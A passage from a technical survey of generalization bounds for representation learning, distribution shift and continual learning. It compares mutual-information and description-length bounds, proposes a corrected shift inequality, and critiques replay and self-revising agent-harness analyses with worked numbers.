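I(X;Z|Y) is the information that the representation carries about the input beyond what the label Y reveals. It can be zero if the representation keeps only what matters for the label, whereas I(X;Z) must be above zero for the representation to be useful. This case covers a network whose lower layers were trained on a large public dataset and stay fixed while the upper layers learn a new task. *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (2019) had already shown that compression alone is not enough for generalization once the encoder learns from the same data.

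For an encoder φ trained on the same data, Kawaguchi and colleagues add the information that the encoder carries about the training set:

√( (I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S) + 1) / n ).

The memorising encoder stores all its records, so I(φ;S) grows with n and the bound does not shrink. The added term measures the overfitting that Wang's bound misses. But it depends on the distribution of training sets, so the learner can't compute it exactly and has to replace it with an upper limit, such as the number of bits needed to store the encoder.

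Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024), in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, doubt that I(X;Z) is the right quantity for a generalization bound. They find the existing bounds based on it unconvincing, including Kawaguchi and colleagues'. I(X;Z) can be infinite for a deterministic network with continuous inputs, and it stays the same under any reversible relabelling of the representation, no matter how complicated the relabelling makes the decision rule.

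They instead measure how briefly one can describe the representations of the training set and an equally large test set together, using a prior that treats the two sets alike. The memorising encoder does badly by this measure, because it marks the dogs in the training set but not those in the test set, and the prior can't anticipate which are which. For K classes and a description length of C, the bound on the gap has the form

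2√( (2C + K + 2) / n ).

With 60,000 examples, ten classes and a description length of 500, this is 0.26. The bound stays finite for deterministic encoders and holds for any decoder. *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors* (2025) also argues for description length over mutual information. All these guarantees apply only to data from the original distribution, so none of them limits the error on foxes.

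### A corrected inequality

Wang's three parts can be kept by adding a term for distribution shift to the earlier certificate for unknown classes, (1 − p)B + pη. Here B is the PAC-Bayes bound for known classes, p the share of unknown inputs and η the largest share of them that the predictor accepts. If P and P′ are now the distributions of known classes in the records and in use, then for losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

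R_use ≤ (1 − p) [ B + √( KL(P′‖P) / 2 ) ] + pη.

Suppose B is 0.154, the divergence is at most 0.02 and 10% of arrivals are foxes. A predictor that can only answer "cat" or "dog" has η = 1, and its bound is 0.329. A detector that accepts at most 31% of foxes lowers this to 0.260, provided that B also includes the error from wrongly rejecting cats and dogs.

The shelter can compute B from its records, but limits on the divergence, p and η have to come from elsewhere. (If η is smaller than the expression in brackets, a smaller p gives a higher bound, so an upper limit on p is not enough. The expression in brackets is then itself a valid limit.)

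The theorem by Wu and colleagues offers an alternative closer to Wang's information-theoretic language. When only the unknown share has changed, it implies that

expected risk in use ≤ expected empirical risk + √( ½ ( I(S;W)/n − ln(1 − p) ) ).

For 1,000 records, 20 thresholds, an expected empirical risk of 0.08 and 10% foxes, this formula gives 0.313. Treating the foxes separately and using Xu and Raginsky's theorem for the cats and dogs gives 0.207. The single formula is neater, but about a third of its 0.313 is looseness introduced by the square root.

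### The "dynamic PAC-Bayes" programme

Wang also calls for PAC-Bayes bounds that change over time, with a term I(W_t; D_{t−1}) that measures how much information the current parameters contain about the previous data. This term can limit overfitting to the old data, but it can't show that the learner has remembered them. For example, a learner that resets its parameters before every task has I(W_t; D_{t−1}) = 0. Its average loss on the old data is then an unbiased estimate of its risk on the old task, but both the loss and the risk may be 50%.

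The bounds for data streams already contain a more suitable quantity, the KL divergence of today's posterior from yesterday's. On average, this divergence is at least the information that today's parameters carry about today's data, given everything that came before. Haddouche and Guedj's training bound sums these divergences over examples, and Friedman and Meir's bound sums them over tasks. These results cover the part of the programme about learning new material. The forgetting bounds cover another part, which requires old data or a limit on how far the posterior moves.

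For learners that replay stored examples, Wen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning*, use the information that the parameters carry about the current data and the replay buffer together. With m stored examples, n current ones and losses between 0 and 1, their basic bound on the expected gap is an average over possible buffers of

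√( I(W; buffer, current data) / (2(m + n)) ).

If this information is 20, with 200 stored and 1,000 current examples, the gap is at most 0.091. Wen and colleagues treat the training loss as an unbiased estimate of the average risk over all tasks, but this is true only if the loss gives the old tasks the same weight as that average does. Suppose there are nine old tasks and one current task, and a fixed predictor errs on half of the old examples and none of the current ones. Its parameters carry no information about the data, so the bound on the gap is zero. The expected training loss is 0.083, because only a sixth of the examples are old, yet the average risk over the ten tasks is 0.45. The argument does support a bound on an average risk that weights each task by the number of examples used from it.

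Wen and colleagues also derive tighter bounds from the model's losses, which are much easier to measure than the information in millions of parameters. These bounds pair each training example with a held-out one, so testing the model directly on held-out data would again be a simpler way to certify its performance. The bounds are more useful for explaining replay. None of them covers a task the learner hasn't encountered.

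### Other proposals from 2025 and 2026

*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) considers AI agents that revise their own harness, meaning the software, skills and stored memories around a model. Each round's tasks come from a distribution that may differ from the last round's. The analysis assumes that tasks are independent within and across rounds and that the agent's behaviour doesn't affect the distributions. It applies Hoeffding's inequality to all the comparisons used to decide whether to accept a revision. For 1,000 comparisons, each estimated from 500 tasks, and δ = 0.05, the margin for a loss between 0 and 1 would be about 0.10.

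This certificate is valid for the distributions tested, but a revision that passes on this month's tasks may fail on next month's. The paper adds that if an automatic evaluator scores the tasks, the guarantee covers only the loss defined by that evaluator, unless executable checks or independent human assessments limit the evaluator's error. Related user sessions need a different analysis because they aren't independent examples.

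*To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) allows the data distribution to shift at every task boundary instead of assuming it is fixed, but the statistics of these shifts must be stable over the period in question. If they change, a fixed choice of how much past data to use may no longer be best, and the learner has to adapt it. The theory covers tasks with quadratic losses, so it can guide the design of a learner but doesn't certify a neural network.

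Some papers on changing data apply PAC-Bayes only to a part of the problem where the data doesn't change. *Continual Segmentation under Joint Nonstationarity* (2026) restates McAllester's theorem for a single training set and calculates the KL divergence for its own Gaussian posterior. This calculation can help compare posteriors on that training set, but the theorem has no term for a later change in the data.

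Enabe and Provasi's reweighted bound does allow for such a change. In a simulation built to satisfy covariate shift, with the true density ratio known, the time-uniform version held in all 100 runs, but the bounds they reported for real shifts often failed.
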